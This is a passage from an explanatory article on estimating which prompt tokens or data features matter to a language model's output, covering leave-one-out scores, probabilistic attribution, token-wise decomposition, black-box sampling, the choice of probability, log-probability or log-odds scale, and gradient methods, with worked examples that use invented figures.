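# Can a Language Model's Output Probabilities Show Which Tokens or Features Matter?

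## What does it mean to say a token or feature is important?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to produce replies one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Researchers also use them to estimate which parts of an input matter. For example, they delete a word from a question and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. The result is an attribution score, a number that estimates how much one part of the input contributed to one output. The same method can score whole sentences or the columns of a data table, and any input scored this way is called a feature.

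These scores are fairly easy to compute but harder to interpret, mostly because "important" has more than one meaning, and a score that is right under one meaning can be wrong under another.

### From a prompt to a probability

Consider this prompt: *The sentiment of the review "Spielberg directed this dull film" is:*

A model can classify the review by continuing the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a prompt of the same form and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A token is the unit that the model reads and predicts, either a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are one token, while an unusual name may take two or three. For simplicity, we count each of the five words in the review as one token.

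The model first computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score and can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total, which makes them sum to 1. For a token *i* with logit $u_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Real vocabularies hold roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose this one held four, with the logits that Jurafsky and Martin use in their own worked example:

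| Next token | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| negative | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| mixed | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| unclear | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

This imagined model gets the review wrong because it gives "positive" the highest probability. The arithmetic allows this error. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* puts it, high probability means "typical, not correct".

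Under softmax, each probability depends on all the logits. If the logit of "negative" dropped from 0.9 to −1, the probability of "positive" would rise from 0.44 to 0.61, even though its own logit stayed the same. So two researchers who delete the same word can disagree about whether the deletion had any effect if one measures the logit and the other measures the probability.

Most responses are longer than one token. The model then computes a fresh set of probabilities at each step, given the prompt and the tokens it has already produced, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps. For a prompt *x* and a response of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$,

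$$P(r_1,\dots,r_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(r_t \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

If "overall" has probability 0.25 after "positive", the response "positive overall" has probability 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11. These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 10⁻³⁰, so researchers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying. The product also applies to only one exact wording, so "positive on the whole" has a different probability even though it means the same. A chatbot window does not show these numbers. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that anyone who runs a model on their own machine can easily read them off.

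### Three senses of importance

"'Spielberg' is important here" could be a claim about the model, about film reviews in general, or about what a reader would point to.

A token is important to the model if the model's output depended on it. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines the opposite case, in which a feature is *irrelevant* to the model. Feature *j* is irrelevant if some function *g* gives the same output without it, so that $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every input *x*, where *f* is the model's prediction function and $x_{-j}$ is the input without feature *j*. The paper also gives a weaker, local version, which requires this only for inputs near the one in question. People often have the local version in mind when they explain a single answer, since a model could ignore "Spielberg" in this review and depend on it heavily in the next.

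A claim about the data concerns a collection of reviews and their labels, and doesn't depend on any particular model. A word is important in this sense if it helps predict the label. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish two tests. The first is whether the word and the label are statistically dependent, and the second is whether the word adds information about the label once all the other words are known. The tests can give different results. If "dull" and "tedious" always appeared together, each would predict a bad review, but neither would add information once the other was known.

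"Spielberg" is important in the data sense. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a simple classifier to movie-review sentences and found "spielberg" among the words with large positive weights, along with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". Many of Spielberg's films have had good reviews, so the name predicts praise without expressing any. They also matched sentences with similar contexts, such as "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" and "it works under the direction of kevin", which were both positive. A word can therefore predict the label without causing it. Raskutti and colleagues treat causal effect as a separate notion, tested by whether the outcome would change if someone intervened on the feature.

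In the remaining sense, a token or feature is important if people judge it to be. Nearly any reader would say that "dull" is the word that settles the review's sentiment. Wang and Culotta needed this kind of judgement for their study, so they had two annotators mark words as genuine or spurious signs of sentiment. The annotators agreed about 96% of the time.

Here is how the five tokens might rank in each sense, with 1 the most important. The rankings are invented. They reflect only the size of each token's effect, ignoring that "Spielberg" pushes towards "positive" and "dull" towards "negative".

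| Token | This model's output | The data | A reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| directed | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| this | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| dull | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| film | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The first column is specific to the imagined model that predicted "positive". If we replace it with a model that doesn't use directors' names and predicts "negative", that column changes but the other two don't. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that even two models with indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradictory attributions for the same input.

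The mistaken model is fairly plausible for older classifiers. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examined RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, after training on movie reviews, and found "Spielberg" among genuinely positive words in the model's internal representation. RoBERTa is tiny by 2026 standards, and the finding is not evidence that a current large model would make this mistake on the review.

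Which sense of importance to use depends on the purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* using Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features, including age and blood pressure but not body mass index. A version of the Shapley value that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit, because the model never used it, while a version that preserves those correlations gave it some.

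Both versions are valid. Chen and colleagues next looked at loan applications, where a rejected applicant has to deal with one particular bank's model and wants to know what to change. Changing the features that the first version ranked highest lowered the model's predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the second ranked highest. They then simulated a search for genes, where a biologist wants to learn about the genes and isn't tied to any particular model. Of the 1,000 simulated genes, 40 drove the response to a drug, and the second version recovered more of those 40 than the first.

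### What the scores are supposed to measure

Researchers derive three main kinds of importance score from language models. A leave-one-out score is the change in the answer's probability, or in some function of it, when they remove one feature from the input, such as the word "dull". A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If "dull" had probability 0.01 after "Spielberg directed this", its surprisal is about 4.6, using natural logarithms. To score data features, researchers prompt a language model about the variables in a dataset, such as a film's director and the length of the review, and read from its output how much each should help predict the outcome.

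These scores appear to measure different things. Leave-one-out scores concern a particular model and a particular answer. Surprisal doesn't involve the answer, so connecting it to importance requires a further argument. Scores for data features are used to make claims about the data, regardless of what happened inside the model that produced them.

Even the people who propose an importance score don't always make clear what it is meant to show. Shilpika and colleagues score a prompt token by the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the response given the full prompt and its probability when that token's value is unknown. They write that the score determines the importance of tokens in a prompt, but also that their work doesn't attempt to describe the "model decision process" and concerns only the distribution of text. So they don't claim that a high score for a token such as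 "Spielberg" explains how the model reached its answer.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, validity and reliability

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish two qualities of an explanation that earlier work had sometimes confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. For an attribution score, that means how accurately it reflects what the output depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. If a tool highlighted "dull" as the main reason for the imagined model's answer, most readers would find the explanation convincing, but it would be unfaithful because the answer depended more on "Spielberg".

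Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, use X-rays to illustrate the danger. A cancer centre puts a timestamp on its images, and a model may learn to detect the timestamp while doctors look at the tissue. An explanation that highlights tissue would please the doctors even if the model used the timestamp.

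Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose, rather than simply whether it is faithful. The degree is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions and give results that vary across tasks and models.

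Validity is the broader idea, borrowed from the theory of measurement: does a measure capture the thing that people say it measures? Zhou and colleagues put the problem well. An attribution method computes some mathematical property of a model, and it is the step from that property to the word "importance" that needs justifying. Validity therefore belongs to a score together with a claim, and never to the score alone. A high score for "Spielberg" could be valid as a statement about film reviews and invalid as a statement about a model that ignores names. (The word has a narrower use as well. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution valid only if the model's training included inputs altered in the way the attribution requires, such as inputs with a token masked out.)

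Tests of explanations can use the wrong sense of "important". *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses a benchmark of tetromino images and counts a pixel as truly important if it has a statistical relationship with the target, which is the data sense. This benchmark would penalize an explanation for correctly showing that a model depends on a pixel without that relationship.

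A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result despite changes that shouldn't matter. Computing the surprisal of "dull" a hundred times with the same model and prompt should give practically the same number each time, but that agreement doesn't show that surprisal is importance. Another score might target the right notion of importance and still rank the tokens differently whenever someone rewords the question. Raskutti and colleagues describe both failures, noting that a conclusion can be stable but consistently target the wrong notion of relevance, or target the right one but be unstable.

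### How to compare two rankings

Researchers often check one set of scores against another by comparing the order in which they put the tokens. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which goes through every pair of tokens and counts how many pairs the two rankings place in the same order (*C*) and how many in opposite orders (*D*). For *n* tokens without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

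Five tokens make ten pairs. In the table of rankings, "Spielberg" is above "dull", "film" and "directed" in the model's column but below all three in the reader's, so three pairs are in opposite orders. The other seven pairs match, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Spearman's rho, a related measure based on the squared differences in rank, also happens to be 0.4 here.

A tau of 0.4 is weak evidence with only five tokens. Of the 120 possible orderings, 29 would agree with the reader's at least that well, so a random ordering would do so about a quarter of the time. Tau also gives every pair equal weight. It is 0.8 between the model's column and the data column, even though the one pair out of order, "Spielberg" and "dull", decides the answer.

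*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), which computed tau over all the tokens of each input, raises a more basic doubt. People may be sure about a few strongly positive or negative words but have no firm view about the rest, so several rankings can be equally plausible. Few readers would insist that "film" matters more than "directed" in the Spielberg review, yet swapping those two in the reader's column lowers tau from 0.4 to 0.2.

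## How is importance computed from a change in output probability?

A leave-one-out score compares the probability of an answer with and without one word of the prompt. Other methods keep this comparison but replace the word instead of deleting it, or subtract its effect partway through the model's computation. Researchers also have to choose a scale, because the same change can be large in log-odds but small in probability.

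### Leaving out one word at a time

The imagined model in the previous section read "Spielberg directed this dull film" and gave "positive" a probability of 0.44. To find the leave-one-out score of "Spielberg", we delete that word, leave the rest of the prompt alone and read off the probability of "positive" again. If it has fallen to 0.27, the score is 0.44 − 0.27 = 0.17. We then put "Spielberg" back and delete the next word. For an output token *y* and a prompt *x*, the score of feature *j* is

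$$s_j = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{-j})$$

Here are invented results for all five words:

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| directed | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| this | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.56 | −0.12 |
| film | 0.41 | 0.03 |

"Dull" has a negative score because it lowered the probability of "positive". The scores apply only to "positive". Deleting "dull" reduces the combined probability of the other three outputs by 0.12, so a researcher who had chosen "negative" as the output would probably have found a positive score for "dull".

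For a response of several tokens, researchers usually keep the response that the model originally gave and compute how probable that exact text would be after the altered prompt. The model doesn't write a new one. *AttriBoT* (2024), which scores the sources that a model receives along with a question, does this with log probabilities:

$$s_j = \log P(r \mid x) - \log P(r \mid x_{-j}) = \sum_{t} \log \frac{P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})}{P(r_t \mid x_{-j}, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})}$$

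Suppose the response is "positive overall", with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.25 for its two tokens. Deleting "Spielberg" changes these to 0.27 and 0.26. The first token adds ln(0.44/0.27) = 0.49 to the score and the second adds ln(0.25/0.26) = −0.04, for a total of 0.45.

The probability of "overall" barely changes because the model has just read "positive" and can predict "overall" from that. The same thing happens throughout long responses. If a response gives its answer in the first sentence and repeats it in the fifth, the model can copy the answer from its own earlier text, so the repetition adds little to the score of the prompt word that produced the answer. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) divides the sum by the number of response tokens. This doesn't change how the prompt words rank within one response, but a word that determines only one early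 token gets a smaller score in a longer response.

Recent papers also disagree about what to do with negative scores. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* drops the sign because a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the word. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero and divides each remaining score by their total. If there are *k* passages, the method credits a passage for the response only if its share is at least 1/*k*, and attributes the rest to what the model already knew. Applied to our five words and the response "positive", this rule gives "Spielberg" 84% of the total and credits no other word, not even "dull", which moved the probability more than "film" did. We can drop the sign to find words the output depended on, or keep only positive scores to find words that supported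 the answer.

Leave-one-out runs the model once on the full prompt and once for each deletion, which is slow for long prompts. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that if the model meets a certain stability condition, the number of runs needed to estimate all the scores depends on how much error the researcher will accept, not on the length of the prompt. So far they have tried this method on a small retrieval task.

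### Averaging over every possible replacement

Deleting "dull" leaves a different and shorter sentence, "Spielberg directed this film". Shilpika and colleagues avoid this by keeping the position and treating the word in it as unknown. Write $x_{j=?}$ for the prompt with position *j* unknown and $x_{j=v}$ for the prompt with the token *v* there. Their Probabilistic Attribution score is

$$A_j = \log \frac{P(r \mid x)}{P(r \mid x_{j=?})}$$

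A language model can't read a prompt with an unknown word in it, so the denominator has to come from prompts that it can read. By the ordinary rules of probability, it is an average over everything that might fill the gap:

$$P(r \mid x_{j=?}) = \sum_{v} w(v)\, P(r \mid x_{j=v})$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the weight *w(v)* is the probability that *v* would fill the gap given all the other words in the prompt. The response probabilities are easy to get by putting each *v* in the gap and running the model. The weights take more work, because the model predicts from left to right. It can report how probable "dull" is after "Spielberg directed this", but that figure ignores the word "film", which comes later. Bayes' rule brings in the later words:

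$$w(v) = \frac{P(v \mid \text{before})\; P(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, v)}{\sum_{v'} P(v' \mid \text{before})\; P(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, v')}$$

"Before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of the gap. Every factor on the right side of the equation is a left-to-right prediction, so the model can compute all of them.

Suppose that a better model labels the review "negative" with probability 0.8 and that only three words could fill the gap.

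| Word in the gap | Probability after "Spielberg directed this" | Probability of the rest of the prompt | Product | Weight | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| long | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| lovely | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54, and the score of "dull" is ln(0.8/0.54) = 0.39. This means "negative" is about 1.5 times as probable with "dull" in place as it would be if that word were unknown.

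The average includes the real word, which limits how high that word's score can go. The denominator is at least *w* × *P(r | x)*, where *w* is the weight of the real word, so the score can't exceed −ln *w*. This limit is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 for "dull" and close to zero for a word that the context makes nearly certain.

Averaging can hide a real dependence. Suppose the prompt is "Copy this line: To be, or not to be, that is the question", and the model copies the line with probability 0.99. The line is so famous that "question" has a weight of 0.99 in the average. If the prompt had ended in "answer", the model would have copied "answer", and the original response would have had a probability near zero. The response therefore depends heavily on the last word, but the average is about 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98, so "question" scores only 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01.

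A word that makes no difference to the response also scores near zero, just as a predictable word does. The score alone can't separate the two cases, but the weights can. Shilpika and colleagues measured how widely the weights were spread at each position, using seven prompts and eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Near-zero scores mostly occurred at positions where few words would have fit, so most of them belonged to predictable words. In two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, many occurred at positions where plenty of words would have fit and the choice didn't affect the response.

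We can also read the score in the other direction, using Bayes' rule. If we hid the word and then learned that the label was "negative", the probability that the word was "dull" would rise from 0.5 to 0.4/0.54 = 0.74, the same factor of one and a half. The score therefore measures how strongly a word and a response are associated in the text distribution the model has learned.

Scores can be negative here too, when a typical replacement would have made the response more probable. In one prompt to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the heading "Passage" was split into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score. The model's response was garbled, but it became coherent when the heading was changed to "Sentence", which, judging by the scores, seemed likely to work better.

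The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full average for a 20-token prompt requires running the model on a million versions of the prompt, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. The paper suggests summing over only the most probable replacements but doesn't test how much that would change the scores.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) had already averaged over replacements in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. They weighted each replacement by its probability under BERT, which reads the text on both sides of a gap and so doesn't need Bayes' rule. These probabilities may differ from those of the model under study. They also skipped any replacement whose probability fell below a threshold. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, save time by replacing a random 30% of the tokens at once with suggestions from RoBERTa. If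 the probability of the next token falls, they raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others, then repeat with another random set.

### Subtracting a token inside the model

The methods so far change the prompt and run the model again. Oh and Schuler (2023) run the model once on the full prompt and then subtract one token's contribution from the logits (*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*).

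Nearly all current language models are Transformers. A Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds in information from earlier tokens, using weights that the model computes afresh for each prompt. Oh and Schuler split every list into one part per input token, plus a remainder that belongs to no token in particular, and carry the parts through all the layers:

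1. Attention is a weighted sum, so once the weights are known, each part can go through it separately.
2. Each layer also rescales its lists by dividing by a standard deviation. Oh and Schuler divide every part by the standard deviation of the whole list.
3. Another step applies a curved function. They replace the curve with its tangent line at the value the model actually reached, which gives the same output at that point and lets them divide it among the parts.

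At the end, the parts add up exactly to the model's logits:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_k \mathbf{z}'_k + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ holds the logits for the whole vocabulary, $\mathbf{z}'_k$ is the contribution of input token *k*, and $\mathbf{b}$ is the remainder. Subtracting $\mathbf{z}'_k$ from $\mathbf{z}$ removes the token's contribution. The token's score is how much the log probability of the output falls when softmax is applied to $\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}'_k$ instead of $\mathbf{z}$.

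Our first imagined model had logits of 1.2 for "positive", 0.9 for "negative", 0.1 for "mixed" and −0.5 for "unclear". Suppose "Spielberg" contributed 0.8 to "positive", −0.1 to "negative" and nothing to the other two. Subtracting these contributions leaves logits of 0.4, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.5, and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.44 to 0.25. Oh and Schuler use base-2 logarithms, so the score for "Spielberg" is log₂(0.44/0.25), or about 0.8.

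The parts of the decomposition sum exactly to the real logits, but 0.25 isn't necessarily the probability the model would give if "Spielberg" were absent. The attention weights, standard deviations and tangent lines all come from a run that included "Spielberg", and without it the model would have attended to the other words differently. Deletion includes that adjustment, which is why it could give 0.27 when subtraction gives 0.25. Both scores measure what the output depended on, but subtraction leaves out any effect a word has by changing how the model processes the other words.

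The method also works for words with several tokens. One can subtract the contributions of all the tokens in a context word together, and add up the changes in log probability for the tokens in a predicted word. The single run is slower than a normal one because the model has to keep the contributions separate throughout.

Oh and Schuler applied this to OPT, a 125-million-parameter model, and found that the highest-scoring context words tended to be those that often occur alongside the predicted word, as "wedding" does with "groom". Grammatical links mattered less, and whether two words referred to the same thing mattered less still. This model is very small by current standards, so a 2026 model may well behave differently. Oh and Schuler's scores also correlated only weakly with attention weights, so the two aren't interchangeable, but we can't tell from this which is the better guide to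 importance.

### When the model hides its probabilities

Some commercial services return text without probabilities. You can still estimate the probability of a one-word answer by running the same prompt many times and counting how often the answer appears. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this method to estimate next-token probabilities from up to 16 samples per text. With OLMo-7B, an open model whose real probabilities were available, the estimates ranked the texts in much the same order as the real values.

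Leave-one-out scores require more precision than that, because they depend on differences that may be small. Deleting "film" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.44 to 0.41. We would need about 2,200 samples of each prompt to make that gap of 0.03 twice its standard error. Sampling can also miss rare answers. A token with a probability of 0.01 will be missing from a batch of 16 samples about 85% of the time, and its estimated probability will then be zero, which makes the logarithm undefined.

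Counting fails altogether for long responses, since the same wording hardly ever comes up twice. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare meanings instead. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, works like this:

1. Sample a set of responses to the original prompt.
2. Swap one token for a near neighbour, meaning a token that an embedding function places close to it. (An embedding function turns text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists.)
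3. Sample a set of responses to the altered prompt.
4. Embed all the responses and measure how similar they are to each other, both within the original set and between the two sets.
5. Score the token by how far the between-set similarities depart from the within-set ones, and compute a p-value for the difference.
6. Repeat with other neighbours and average the results.

Comparing whole sets of responses matters because a chatbot's responses vary even when the prompt stays the same. In the paper's clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, so their ranking could have been due to chance.

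Unlike leave-one-out, this score measures what happens when a word changes slightly, and the size of that change varies from word to word. The nearest neighbour of "dull" might be "boring". Swapping them would leave the label the same, so "dull" would score low even if the prediction had depended entirely on it. The nearest neighbour of "Spielberg" might be another director's name, which is a bigger change in some respects and a smaller one in others. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that neighbours can lie at different distances and that good ones can be hard to find.

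They also compared word rankings between seven models and found mostly low rank correlations, including 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They attribute the low correlations to real differences between the models. That may be right, but the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comparison also fluctuated when they used few samples, and they had no known correct ranking to check either model's ranking against.

### Probability, log probability or log-odds

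Suppose deleting a word lowers the probability of one answer from 0.99 to 0.90, and deleting another word in a different prompt lowers the probability of its answer from 0.20 to 0.11. Which word matters more? The log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the chance of the answer divided by the chance of anything else. With natural logarithms, the two changes compare as follows:

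| Change | Fall in probability | Fall in log probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.20 to 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Both changes lower the answer's probability by 9 percentage points. The second is larger in log probability because it nearly halves the answer's probability, while the first, from 99% to 90%, reduces it by only about a tenth. The first is larger in log-odds because it raises the combined probability of all other answers tenfold, from 1% to 10%.

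*Forbidden Facts* (2023) uses log-odds because log probability is insensitive near 1 and plain probability is insensitive near both 0 and 1. This problem is common with confident models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a prediction supported by two cues. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a substantial loss of evidence, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Log-odds become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the 2026 paper limits probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999. Moving the limit tenfold in either direction left the word rankings unchanged.

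I don't think any of these scales is correct in general. Probability is the right scale for measuring how often users would stop seeing an answer, since both changes in the table make the answer appear 9 fewer times in every 100. Log-odds is a better choice for measuring how much evidence a word supplied.

For many purposes, it makes no difference whether we measure the change in probability, log probability or log-odds. If we score the words of one prompt for one output token, every score starts from the same probability, such as 0.44. Log probability and log-odds both rise whenever probability rises, so all three scales rank the words in the same order, starting with the word whose deletion leaves the lowest probability.

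Changes in probability and changes in log probability always rank deletions in the same order only if the scores keep their signs. Suppose one deletion lowers the probability from 0.44 to 0.30 and another raises it from 0.44 to 0.60. If signs are ignored, the second change is larger in probability (0.16 against 0.14) but smaller in log probability (0.31 against 0.38).

The scale can also change the ranking when a researcher combines several changes, for example across many prompts. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) ranked features across many inputs and got a different order from log-odds than from probability.

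The choice between probability and log probability also matters for long responses. Take a two-token response whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Deleting word A lowers the first to 0.6, and deleting word B lowers the second to 0.02. Adding up the falls in probability gives A a score of 0.30 and B a score of 0.08, while adding up the falls in log probability gives A 0.41 and B 1.61. So with log probabilities, an incidental phrase that was already improbable can affect the score more than the token that carries the answer. Using the log-odds of the whole response doesn't help, because a long response has a tiny probability *p*, so 1 − *p* is almost 1 and the log-odds are almost equal to the log probability.

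Averaging over replacements raises the same issue. Suppose the response has probability 0.8. Half the replacements for word C leave that probability unchanged and the other half cut it to 0.01, while every replacement for word D cuts it to 0.3. The average fall in probability is larger for D (0.50 against 0.40), but the average fall in log probability is larger for C (2.19 against 0.98). Probabilistic Attribution averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so it ranks D higher.

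The raw logit can rank deletions differently from all three, even within one prompt, because a token's probability can change while its own logit stays the same. A deletion that only lowers the logit of "positive" from 1.2 to 1.0 reduces its probability from 0.44 to 0.39. One that only raises the logit of "negative" from 0.9 to 2.0 reduces the probability of "positive" to 0.27, yet scores zero on the logit scale. Conversely, a deletion that lowered every logit by 0.5 would score 0.5 but leave all the probabilities unchanged.

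### Why the scale matters more for gradients

Many attribution methods use gradients instead of deleting anything. Gradients measure how fast an output would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether it matters if that output is a logit or a probability. They trained text classifiers to rely on tokens they had planted in the data, then checked how often each method ranked those tokens at the top. The choice made little difference for most gradient methods. The exception was integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at a series of points between a blank input and the real one.

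The reason lies in how their classifiers produce probabilities. There were only two classes, and the model turned a single logit *f* into a probability *p* with a sigmoid function, which makes *f* the log-odds of *p*. The two gradients are then related by

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\, \nabla f$$

At a single input, *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for every token, so switching from logit to probability multiplies all the scores by the same number and can't change their order. Integrated gradients combines gradients from many inputs on a path from a blank input to the real one, and *p* changes along that path. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor falls from 0.25 to 0.01. The probability version therefore gives the earliest points about 25 times as much weight as the last ones, while the logit version weights all points equally.

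Using logits instead of probabilities sometimes made a large difference. For BERT classifiers with a single planted token and a blank input made of mask tokens, integrated gradients found the planted token in 71% of short reviews using logits and 48% using probabilities. For comments labelled as toxic or not, it found the token in 69% using logits and 27% using probabilities. When the blank input was made of padding tokens instead, probabilities did slightly better on short reviews, at 81% compared with 79% for logits.

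Work on images has found the opposite pattern. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a variant of integrated gradients on three datasets with three classifiers each, and logits gave worse results than probabilities in all nine combinations. These classifiers used softmax, so the logit for one class left out the competing classes, whereas the sigmoid logit in the text experiments did not. That may explain part of the difference, but the two papers also measured quality differently, so I wouldn't take either result as a general rule.

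*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compared gradient-based rankings of prompt tokens on all three scales for language models, which also have softmax outputs. Spearman's rho was 0.57 between logit and log probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log probability and probability. The last figure is surprising because the gradient of a probability is *p* times the gradient of its logarithm, so at a single input the two should rank tokens identically (unless *p* is so small that rounding matters). That value makes sense only if some further step, such as averaging over several inputs as integrated gradients does, affects the two scales differently.

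The clearest evidence in favour of log-odds comes from a related problem, which is finding the training documents that taught a model a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. Standard methods score a document by adding up or averaging the gradients of the surprisal of its tokens. Yu and colleagues show that for each token

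$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\, \nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The log-odds gradient is thus multiplied by 0.01 for a token that the model predicts with probability 0.99, and by 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5. After fine-tuning, the model may be most confident about the tokens that state the fact, so they barely affect the standard score. Oh and Schuler had pointed out the same weakness in gradient scores for prompt tokens, which shrink towards zero for every context word when the model is confident about the next word.

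In one test with 50 relevant documents per fact, a method that compares gradients recovered 1% of the relevant documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, while keeping the original scale but counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 30%. Doing both raised it to 100%. On average across all settings, the two changes together improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

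Log-odds also helped in a separate benchmark, where the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Removing the documents ranked highest by a method called TRAK reduced the model's accuracy on the facts by 8% with the standard score and by 40% with log-odds. This is stronger evidence than a change in ranking because it shows that the model had depended more on the documents log-odds picked out.

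These results are about training documents. They are more relevant to gradient scores that sum log probabilities over a long response than to leave-one-out scores for a single prompt and output token. In the gradient scores, the factor of 1 − *p* again shrinks the contribution of every token to which the model gives a high probability. Yu and colleagues tested only single-token answers, so it isn't yet clear how much accuracy gradient scores lose over long responses. The leave-one-out scores don't need log-odds, since the order would be the same anyway.

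## What if several tokens carry the same evidence, or matter only together?

Leave-one-out scores can mislead when two words carry the same evidence, or when neither has any effect without the other. Take two prompts. One asks for the sentiment of the review "A dull, tedious film", which the model labels "negative". The other asks "What is the capital of South Sudan?", and the model answers "Juba". Here are invented probabilities for those answers when we delete some of the words:

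| Words kept | Probability of "negative" | Probability of "Juba" |
|---|---|---|
| both "dull" and "tedious", or both "South" and "Sudan" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| only "dull", or only "South" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| only "tedious", or only "Sudan" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Either "dull" or "tedious" is enough for the model to predict "negative". Deleting only one of them leaves the probability at 0.95, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. Predicting "Juba" requires both "South" and "Sudan", because without "South" the answer is Khartoum, and without "Sudan" the prompt doesn't name a country. Each of those words scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. In both prompts, deleting the two words together lowers the probability by 0.90, but their individual scores add up to 0 for the review and 1.80 for the question.

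Each score correctly measures how far the probability would fall if we deleted that word and nothing else. It would be wrong to conclude from the two zeros that "negative" didn't depend on "dull" or "tedious".

### Necessary words and sufficient words

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives definitions that separate the two prompts. Write *v(S)* for the probability of the answer when we keep only the words in a set *S*, and *N* for all the words under study. For some small tolerance ε,

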